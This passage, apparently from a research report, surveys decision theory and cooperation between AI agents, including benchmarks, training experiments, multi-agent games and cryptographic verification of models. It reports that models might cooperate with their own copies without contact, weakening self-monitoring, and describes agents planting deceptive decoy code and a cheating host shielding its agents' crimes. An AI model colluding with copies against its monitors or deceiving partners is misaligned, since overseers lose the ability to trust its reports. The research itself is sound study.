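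Such an agent treats its own action as evidence. Suppose it is unsure whether the other player is its copy. If it is, the agent's decision to cooperate goes together with the other player's cooperation. So when the agent uses Bayes' rule to condition on its own cooperation, it assigns a higher probability to the other player cooperating too. No signal passes between them, and the agent doesn't need to believe that one does.

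Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium* as a set of policies in which nobody expects to gain by deviating, given a shared account of what the others would do in that case. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies if that account treats the players as independent, and mutual cooperation in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma also qualifies if it treats them as copies. The definition doesn't specify which account is correct, so an agent would have to check this about the other player.

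They also show how agents might learn that they are copies. Two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the payoffs used here, but care only about the current round, so threats of later punishment have no effect. Each starts by assigning probability *α* to the other being its copy, and the remaining probability to the other's policy being drawn at random from a pool. In the first round, each cooperates only if *α* is above 1/2.

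Suppose *α* is 0.2, so both defect. Each then sees the other defect, as a copy would, but many other policies would too. Let *m* be the probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The agent's choice now shifts its estimate that the other will cooperate by 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*m*). This exceeds one half once *m* falls below one quarter, and both cooperate from that round on. If a quarter or more of the pool, weighted by probability, consists of policies that would defect forever, *m* never falls below one quarter and neither agent ever cooperates.

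An impostor can exploit the same process, because an agent that always defects looks like a copy until the embedded agent first cooperates. In that round, the embedded agent gets 0 instead of 1, learns that it was not facing a copy, and goes back to defecting. Losing one point matters little when all the rounds have similar stakes, but the loss could be ruinous if the first round in which the agent cooperates has the highest stakes.

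Meulemans and colleagues argue from simplicity for starting with a high *α*. A world with two copies of one agent takes about half as much information to describe as a world with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple explanations should take copies seriously from the start. They prove that an idealized version of such an agent always sees some link between itself and its surroundings, but not that the link is above one half. The simplicity argument also leaves out strategy, since a developer who could gain from deception may do the extra work of building a more complicated agent.

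The agent's beliefs matter more than the reasoning behind its choice. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of a causal reasoner that starts with probability *α* on the false hypothesis that its own move causes the other player to make the same move. This agent comes to cooperate under the same condition on *α*. They also prove that when agents must learn the rewards as well, almost any behaviour can be stable given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that cooperating would be catastrophic never tries it, so it never learns that it was wrong.

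Many of the same researchers wrote a follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). It reports that agents built on large pretrained models settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally.

### Unequal positions and larger groups

The argument from a twin works best when both players face the same choice. If two copies of one model represent a buyer and a seller, they run the same procedure on different inputs, so the same reasoning can lead one to concede and the other to refuse. The similarity equilibrium of Kundu and colleagues covers only symmetric games, in which switching "in the same way" has a clear meaning.

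Even in a symmetric game, cooperation can fail if differences in training lead the players to disagree about how similar they are. If A puts *b* at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.4, A cooperates, B defects, and A gets 0. The theory may also give no answer for some values of *b*. In a game where two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5 and profit by undercutting the other, no similarity equilibrium exists when *b* is between 0.4 and 0.5.

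Larger groups weaken the guarantee. With *n* players, the chance that all the others switch along with A is *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. Kundu and colleagues prove that in any similarity equilibrium, a player's payoff falls short of what the best shared strategy would give by at most 1 − *b*<sup>*n*−1</sup> times the gap between that player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. If *b* is 0.9, the shortfall is at most 10% of that gap for two players, 19% for three and 61% for ten.

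This is a worst case, and some games require much less similarity. Suppose each player can put one unit into a pot, which is then multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all players. The similarity needed for everyone to contribute is 0.5 with three players and 0.63 with ten, and it never rises above two thirds, because each extra contribution helps even if some players don't contribute.

An agreement that a single defector can ruin is harder to reach. Suppose each player gets 2 if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects, while a cooperator gets 0 if anyone else defects. A player that switches from mutual defection to cooperation can expect 2*b*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, where *n* is the number of players and *b* is their similarity. The switch is worthwhile only if this exceeds 1, which requires a similarity above 0.5 for two players and above about 0.93 for ten.

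## Do present AI models reason about copies of themselves well enough to cooperate?

The argument for cooperating with a twin only helps agents that accept it and act on it. A large language model may know what each decision theory recommends, favour one when asked, and still act differently when it plays a game for points. Researchers have mostly studied knowledge, stated preferences and behaviour separately and on different models, so good results on one of the three don't guarantee good results on the others.

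### Knowing what each theory recommends

The main test of knowledge is DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark). Its 407 multiple-choice questions concern situations where somebody can predict a model's behaviour or the model deals with copies or near-copies of itself (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). A question might ask what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend in such a situation. Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second specialist checked them all. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities.

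In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, with about eight wrong answers. The test is now too easy to distinguish between the best models. The *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, has no section on decision theory.

Applying a named theory to a simple example is easier than judging the quality of an argument. Cooper and colleagues tested the harder skill by collecting 1,461 arguments against positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and comparing models' ratings of them with experts' ratings. The best models scored well below the estimated ceiling. A model can therefore correctly state that EDT recommends cooperating with a copy and still be bad at evaluating the arguments for and against doing so.

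### Which theory models favour

Another 130 questions in DTBench are about a model's own attitudes and have no agreed answers. Some of them concern Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either box B alone or both boxes A and B. In the usual version, box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the player to take only B, and nothing otherwise. Evidential and functional reasoners take only B, while a causal reasoner takes both because the money is already in place.

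Models that know more decision theory side with EDT more often. The same pattern appears again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The card also reports that both knowledge and agreement with EDT rise when a model uses more computing power to reason.

Nobody has established why models with more DTBench knowledge tend to reject causal answers. The correlation is about 0.8 across all the models tested, but it is 0.97 for Anthropic's models and only 0.55 for OpenAI's. Among Anthropic's flagship models, release date predicts attitudes just as well as knowledge does, so the cause could be anything that changed between releases, such as the training text. Alternatively, all models may lean towards EDT, with the weaker ones applying it badly. But general ability still predicted a model's attitude after accounting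 for how well the model understood the particular scenario.

"Sympathy for EDT" may also be the wrong description, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those.

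One of those 12 involved a blackmail letter, and Mythos 5 refused to pay. A perfect predictor sends the letter in only two cases: there is no scandal and the recipient will pay $100 million, or there is a scandal and the recipient won't pay. The scandal would cost $150 million. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying would prove that there is no scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal, and a recipient who always pays gets the letter whenever there is no scandal. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, a recipient who always pays loses $105 million on average, while one who always refuses loses $15 million.

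When researchers asked openly which decision theory is right, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Either EDT or FDT would lead a model to cooperate with an exact copy. Anthropic points out that models with such views might cooperate with their copies even without any contact, which would make it harder to use a model to monitor itself.

### Reasoning or recall?

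These answers may overstate how far the models reason for themselves. In the blackmail transcript, Mythos 5 recognized the problem from a paper on FDT, recalled the paper's conclusion and noted the expected answer. Anthropic accepts that the model's awareness of being evaluated may explain part of the result.

A small change to Newcomb's problem helps separate reasoning from recall. In an informal survey in early 2026, seven leading models all took only box B. The questioner then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only B now yields about $991 on average, and taking both boxes yields about $1,010. An agent following EDT or FDT should therefore take both, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time.

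Only the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi switched. xAI's Grok calculated roughly the same two values and still took only B. A model that keeps its answer after finding that the other choice pays more has probably learned the theory's famous conclusion rather than its method. The survey put each question to most models only once, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's choice. In another informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but took only box B when the prompt told it to ignore what most philosophers think.

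### How training can teach defection

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever earned the most reward. Anthropic mentions an argument that this favours causal reasoning, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that *cause* high reward. The effect is easy to see in a common method that grades each answer against the average for its group of attempts.

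Suppose a model answers the same twin Prisoner's Dilemma 16 times, cooperating in 12 answers and defecting in 4. Each answer's grade is its average payoff against the other 15.

- A cooperating answer meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, and averages 1.47.
- A defecting answer meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, and averages 2.60.

The average grade is 1.75. Training strengthens answers above the average and weakens answers below it, so the model becomes more likely to defect.

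With 16 answers, a defecting answer always scores 1.13 points more than a cooperating one, however many there are of each. If all 16 cooperate, every grade equals the average and the model doesn't change. But if one answer defects by chance, it gets the best grade in the group. The model drifts towards defecting every time, and its average payoff falls from 2 to 1. The method doesn't correct this because it only compares answers within a group. It rewards an answer for what it gains by differing while the other 15 stay the same, which is in effect the dominance argument.

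Comparing whole groups would have the opposite effect. A group's average payoff is 1 plus the share of its answers that cooperate, so strengthening every answer in the higher-scoring groups would teach cooperation.

Researchers tried the within-group method on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. They wrote 32 prompts based on the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, with each payoff one point lower than those used here. In one prompt, two vendors each decide whether to hold or slash a price. Kimi is told that the other vendor has the same weights and is reading the same sheet. At the start of training, Kimi went through the dominance argument, realized that the other vendor would reason identically, and held its price.

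Training on one game, which converged after 70 steps, also changed Kimi's stated views on decision theory. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Kimi never said yes in 20 attempts before training, but said yes 18 times afterwards.

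The change depended on how the researchers worded the question. When they asked whether *LessWrong* recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, the trained model still said no all 20 times. Its written reasoning seems to have led it back to the forum's view that cooperating is rational.

The researchers claim only to have shown that this can happen. They designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train production models on anything so similar to a twin Prisoner's Dilemma. In more general training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more training. Developers might easily override the effect by training for the views they want. Released models have so far trended towards EDT and FDT instead, so either ordinary training exerts little of this pressure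 or something else outweighs it.

### What models do when they play

Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here and told each one to maximize its own points. They also told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and collected ten answers per model at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected essentially every time.

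| Model | Cooperation as stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, with full cooperation starting somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% when similarity is 80%, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both moves at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

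The theory of similarity in the last section puts the threshold at 50%, so the six models that responded fully were somewhat cautious. This may be because of how models interpreted the percentage. In their written reasoning, several took it as the chance that the other player makes the same move, and then had to guess what that player does the rest of the time. Most often they assumed that it defects, which makes cooperation worthwhile above 50%. A few times they assumed that it does the opposite of what they do, which raises the threshold to 75%.

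The models also responded sensibly to changes in the payoffs. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff from a cooperating partner by 3 points, which lowers the theoretical threshold to 20%, and by 7 points, which lowers it to about 11%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated nearly always once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't move the threshold, and it made no real difference to the models' behaviour. A general tendency to cooperate with similar players would not explain why their behaviour followed the thresholds so closely.

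The models' stated reasons fit this too. Another model searched the written reasoning for 17 kinds of justification. Self-interest was important for every model, while concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. Arguments like Hofstadter's, that players who think alike will choose alike, became more common as the players became more similar, appearing in up to 96% of answers. The models seem to have cooperated because they thought it would earn them more points.

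GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, even at 100% similarity, which is a consistent application of causal decision theory (CDT). Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated with a player that was 80% similar but never with one that was 100% similar. This is harder to explain, since no standard decision theory recommends it. The drop in cooperation at 100% disappeared when the prompt named a test that the similarity score supposedly came from.

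Some of the models cooperated significantly less when the prompt described how *different* the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Cooperation also became very difficult with more than two players, although the theoretical threshold is still 50% for the three-player game that Kundu and colleagues describe.

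### Correlation or kinship?

A model that cooperates with its copy might be responding to the link between their choices, or it might just favour its own kind. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel) separates these explanations by analysing more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Cooperation depended on whether the model expected the other player to reach the same conclusion. Models cooperated as much with strangers as with copies when the other player's choices matched their own.

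Under EDT, an agent should respond to the correlation between its own choice and the other agent's. Doing so helps two agents from different companies, which can't appeal to shared identity. It also means that telling a model it faces a copy achieves little unless the model infers that the copy will choose as it does.

Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families. The same instruction to be "rational" made some more cooperative and others less. Two companies could therefore give their agents identical instructions in good faith and get opposite behaviour.

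### Mistaking noise for similarity

In the experiments described so far, the models received a statement about the other player. Real agents would have to decide whether to believe such a statement and whether it is relevant. Kundu and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the similarity score came from one of ten tests, including moral dilemmas, personality questions, an expert-level exam and Newcomb-like problems. Two were deliberately useless because they compared random die rolls and coin tosses.

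The source of the score made very little difference. The prompts encouraged the models to consider whether the test was relevant, but most models treated similar taste in hobbies almost like similar reasoning about strategy. Of the five models in this part of the study, only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that matching coin tosses are no evidence about a player's choices. Even so, when the random score reached 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini and Claude Haiku responded to the random score much as they did to a meaningful one. People make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

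The models also overestimated similarity when they judged it themselves. Each model read another model's answers and reasoning on a test and estimated how similar the two models were, without seeing its own answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models' answers often differed. When Kundu and colleagues calculated similarity from those answers, the models almost always defected and averaged 1.02 points. When the models supplied their own estimates for the same exam, they averaged 1.62 points.

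The generous estimates helped because most of the models made them and acted on them. They would not protect a model against a partner that behaves differently. Kundu and colleagues scored similarity on four tests, and every pair of models scored at least 62%, except on the answer-based scores for the exam. Yet GPT 5.4 mini, one of the five models, defected at every level of stated similarity. A partner that trusts a high score and cooperates with such a player gets 0.

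### Has decision theory stopped being the obstacle?

These experiments fit the first section's test for a bottleneck. Six of the nine models went from always defecting to always cooperating when only the stated similarity changed. They could already reason well enough, but they had lacked a reason to think the other player's choice was linked to theirs. No statement about similarity was enough for GPT 5.4 mini, so its decision theory was the obstacle. However, the game gave the models no way to bind themselves to a conditional rule that the other player could read, which can be enough for a causal reasoner to cooperate.

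On the optimistic view, the remaining failures of reasoning will disappear as models improve. Kundu and colleagues tested fairly cheap models and set their reasoning effort to low where they could. Higher effort brought behaviour closer to the theory. They didn't test Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whose stated views would lead them to cooperate with a copy. On this evidence, ignorance of decision theory is no longer much of an obstacle for the best models.

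It is less clear whether models reliably act on what they know. All the games were for imaginary points, and a model that recognizes a textbook problem may give the textbook answer without being willing to risk anything on it. The Kimi experiment shows that brief training can change a model's position, and Za and colleagues show that an instruction can change its behaviour. A partner therefore has to know about the particular model it is facing, including any later training and its current instructions, rather than rely on what the model's family is known to believe.

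Studying a sample of the other model's behaviour helps somewhat in predicting it. Za and colleagues developed a method that forecasts how a model will act in new scenarios from only 5 to 10 sample scenarios. On average it explained about half the variation in behaviour, and at best 70%. A developer could use this to screen its own models before release. A rival has less reason to trust the result, because the model may recognize the sample scenarios as tests.

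## What makes present AI models cooperate in experiments?

The experiments on similarity changed what the models knew about each other but kept the game the same. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the rules of the game. Some of its rules let models see how other models had behaved before, and some let models bind themselves, so we can directly compare the effects of information and enforcement.

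### Four games and four added rules

CoopEval tested six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every combination of models played each game three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each prompt included an instruction to maximize the model's own points and used neutral labels for the moves, so that models couldn't recognize a famous game by its vocabulary.

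One of the four games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used in this report. Two others, described earlier, were the pricing game, in which two sellers gain by undercutting each other, and the three-player game with a shared pot. In the fourth, the Trust Game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Selfish players who reason correctly defect in all four games.

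Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they see what everyone did in the last three rounds. This gives them information about each other and a chance to retaliate in later rounds.

*Reputation* uses the same 80% chance and the same three rounds of history, but each player gets a new partner every round. A player may never again meet a partner that cheated it, so other players have to punish the cheat. In the simpler version, a player sees its partner's recent games. In the fuller version, it also sees the earlier games of that partner's partners, and so on back. If B defected last round, this extra history can help A tell whether B was cheating an honest player or punishing a cheat.

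*Mediation* lets each player delegate its move to a third party, the mediator. A typical mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Suppose B delegates. A then gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting on its own, because the mediator defects for B. If B doesn't delegate but A does, the mediator defects for A, which is what A would have done anyway. So A never does worse by delegating. The mediator works like the conditional programs of program equilibrium, except that a third party applies the rule and neither player has to read the other's code.

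*Contracts* add an enforced payment. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which a player who defects pays the other 2 points. Defecting gains only 1 point before the payment, so cooperation is now the dominant choice.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each model proposed one, all of them voted, and the winning proposal went into the game. A player could still refuse to delegate to a mediator, and a contract took effect only if every player signed.

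Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four rules can support full cooperation among selfish, rational players. For repetition and reputation, the proof assumes that another round is likely enough. Universal defection is still an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't predict what models will do.

### What the models did

Each score below is an average over all models and all four games. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

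| Added rule | What it supplies | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | Information about strangers and their past partners | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler history | Information about strangers | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | Information about a partner and a future with it | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | A binding delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
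| Contracts | An enforced payment | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its decisions in most of the games, and the others exploited it.

The last column comes from a simulation. All six models start with equal shares of a population, and those that score above average become more common over 1,000 steps, as might happen if users kept switching to whichever agent earned them more. Without an added rule, this process drives out GPT-4o and the little cooperation there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it drives out the models that cooperate badly, and almost all of the remaining population cooperates.

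Converting the published payoffs for each game to the same scale shows that the ranking isn't uniform.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Pricing | Shared pot | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
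| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Repetition nearly matches the binding devices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and beats them in the Trust Game. It falls far behind them in the pricing and shared-pot games, where GPT 5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before they had seen any other player defect.

Contracts also had a drawback that the averages don't show. They move points between players, so one model can score above 1 by taking points from another. In the shared-pot game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if everyone defects, while Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if everyone cooperates. Claude's result varied a lot between repeats, but it illustrates that a badly drafted contract also binds the player it harms.

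### Why reputation did so badly

Repetition scored almost twice as high as the better version of reputation, even though both gave the models equally long histories and the same chance of another round. The amount of information can't explain that gap. The difference was that under repetition, the partner who suffered a defection would respond to it, while under reputation, the response would come from a stranger who read about it later.

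Under reputation, the models cooperated less with players who had cooperated in the previous round than with players who had no history, though the system is meant to reward good conduct. Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT 5.2 classify the reasons the models wrote for their decisions. The models cited uncertainty about what the other player intended in 58% of decisions under reputation, far more than under any other rule.

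Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that some rules make it easier than others for an agent to see what to do. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves the agent to decide only whether to delegate. With a history, the agent has to interpret it before deciding, and a longer history may just add clutter.

The evidence for that last idea is thin. The fuller version of reputation scored lower than the simpler one in every game, but when Tewolde and colleagues varied the settings in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it scored higher in two of the five. Reputation also tended to work *better* when another round was less likely, which is a firmer sign of a problem. In theory, a shorter future weakens the incentive to cooperate, so the models probably weren't weighing that incentive correctly.

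### Does enforcement beat information?

In CoopEval's mixed population, the models defected almost every time in the plain game, and the reason they wrote most often was their own payoff. When a contract changed the payoff for defecting, most of them cooperated for that same reason. They didn't have to believe that their choice was linked to anyone else's. This fits what the verification view predicts for parties that reason from dominance.

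After selection, however, repetition does as well as the binding devices, and it needs no mediator or enforcer. Binding devices therefore do better than repetition mainly in populations that include models that play erratically or misjudge their own interest. Tewolde also cautions that CoopEval compares particular versions of each rule. For example, its reputation system gave players no way to agree on what counts as bad conduct, whereas players voted on their mediators and contracts.

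The larger gap for the bottleneck question is that CoopEval never varied verification. The experimenters' software ran each mediator exactly as described, moved every payment that a contract required, and reported past moves truthfully, so there was no risk of a dishonest mediator or a hidden defection. CoopEval shows what commitment and enforcement add when verification is perfect and effortless, but it does not measure how much effort verification would take.

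Baseline cooperation may also differ between models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with around 37% for people in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas. Cooperation can also arise without special devices, since every model tested in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sometimes comforted a struggling model or gave something up to help one.

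### When the devices can fail

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, let agents break their contracts by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produced one good and had to barter for two others they needed over 200 rounds. From round 51, the researchers added agents programmed always to cheat, which made up 16 of the 34 agents by the end.

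A trader that broke a contract had to give its victim 6 points, twice the value of one unit of goods, but agents still broke 21% of the contracts that came due. The agents programmed to cheat may account for many of these breaches. Contracts also discouraged honest agents, because signing took several steps and exposed them to a penalty. They made fewer than a quarter as many trades as agents with no added rule.

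| Added rule | Total points per honest agent |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Reputation scores, plus the power to cut off partners | 1,352 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Paying to punish others | 685 |

Mediation came first, and here too the software guaranteed that a trade went through once both sides had delegated it. Reputation scores helped only when agents could drop bad partners. On their own, the scores may have added little, because agents in every condition could already see their own history with each partner. Enforcement did worst of all when agents had to pay for it themselves, since each preferred to leave the expense to others. Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with one model, so small differences mean little. But contracts ranked first in CoopEval and below the baseline here, which suggests that their success depends heavily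 on reliable and convenient enforcement.

A mediator can also be dishonest. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put agents from three organizations in a simulated town where they could steal, attack each other and burn buildings. One organization hosted the system that blocked crimes and judged complaints. With an honest host, there were no crimes. When the host cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. The other agents kept filing complaints, and none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organization.

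Having every organization check a shared, signed record for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in all ten runs. Hyland-Wood and his colleagues were testing technology they had designed, only Grok models took part, and the agents could not attack the record. Still, the case shows that parties who hand enforcement to a third party need to verify what it does, even though they no longer need to inspect each other so closely.

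### Can models use each other's code?

CoopEval left out programs that read each other's code, the device with the most theory behind it. People have found this device hard to use in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts a 2013 tournament in which programs received their opponents' source code and the top three finishers ignored it and played at random.

Language models read code much better than those programs did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a random string. Programs that made random choices were harder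 to predict.

That may be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose a reader makes mistakes equally often about cooperators and defectors, catching 88% of defectors and wrongly flagging 12% of cooperators. By the earlier formula for false alarms, it needs to catch only 56% of defectors for honesty to be the better choice. But the people who wrote these programs had no reason to disguise them, and a program that always cooperates is the easiest opponent to predict.

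Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write its own programs. Two agents played ten matches of ten rounds each and rewrote their programs between matches, after seeing each other's previous code. During a match, each program could also read its opponent's current code. Some agents had instructions to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's logic. The deceptive ones tried to exploit weaknesses and planted misleading code. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. Its finished program left out the decoy and made the prediction openly. Overall, the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their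 opponents.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which don't need the opponent's code. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play. In a simulation where higher-scoring types spread, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while plain score-maximizers took over in the coin game.

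A separate experiment comes closer to program equilibrium. Pairs of agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with *similar* programs, without agreeing on any text beforehand. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. So models can avoid the old problem that a single extra space stops copies of a program from cooperating. But the agents were told to write this kind of program and advised to consider starting cooperatively, so the result doesn't show that they would choose to do so on their own.

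In Glass's game, strategies are short documents in plain English rather than code. A language model reads both players' documents and decides whether the first player shares a sum of money or keeps it. Among nine strategies, those that shared with cooperators and kept the money when facing exploiters did best, while always sharing or always keeping did worse. Sharing required a relatively small sacrifice, since a player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, compared with twice as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. A language model doesn't defect for lack of a proof, as a proof-searching program does, but its verdict is sometimes wrong. Because the same model applied every document as written, no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

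## How could one AI check what another is running?

In Glass's game, the organizer's software acted on each strategy as published. Two AI agents that belong to rival companies have no such organizer. If agent A sends agent B a file and claims it is A's own code, B has to establish four things before relying on the file.

1. The file is one particular program or set of weights, and A can't later pass off a different one as the same.
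2. A's machine is really running it.
3. A won't replace it before the agreement ends.
4. It will behave as A has agreed.

| Technique | Identifies the code or weights | Shows what the machine runs | Rules out replacement | Shows that it will behave as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to weights | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | Yes, if the device and its surroundings are sound | No, but fresh reports reveal a swap | No |
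| Proof of a computation | Yes, together with a commitment | Partly, by tying one output to the weights | No | Only for that output |
| Formal verification | No | No | No | Yes, for small programs with a clear specification |
| Interpretability | No | No | No | Some evidence |
| Behavioural tests | No | No | No | Some evidence, if the system can't recognize a test |

Nothing in the table rules out replacing an AI after it has been checked. B can demand fresh evidence every hour, but this reveals a replacement only after it has happened. Alternatively, the two sides can arrange for a replacement to have nothing left to control.

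### Proving where an answer came from

A can identify its model without revealing the weights. To do this, it publishes a cryptographic commitment, which is a short fingerprint computed from all the weights. Changing any weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second set of weights that matches. But A can publish a fingerprint of weights that it never uses.

The obvious way for one AI, B, to check another AI's output is to run the same model on the same input and compare the results. B needs the other system's weights and prompt to do this, and a rival will rarely share them. Even with both, B may get a different answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models can give different outputs from run to run even when they always pick the most probable token.

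A can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed weights produced an output, without revealing anything else about the weights.

1. A converts the model into a calculation on whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary model arithmetic depends on how the machine groups its work.
2. A runs the calculation and commits to the intermediate results.
3. Those results have to satisfy a huge set of equations, which cover every multiplication, rounding step and table lookup.
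4. A hash function, applied to A's commitments, picks random points at which A must answer for the equations. A can't choose these points, and a single false result makes its answers fail at almost all of them.

Two systems from November 2026 show what it now costs to check what another AI is running. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its running costs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for models whose weights are already public.

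| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on a single processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
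| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The cost ratios aren't directly comparable, because each system was measured against a different way of running the model. Still, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proved a whole run of a coding assistant in under 100 seconds. Price is no longer much of an obstacle for two agents making one valuable deal, but an agent that works all day and has to prove everything it does would need dozens of times its usual computing power.

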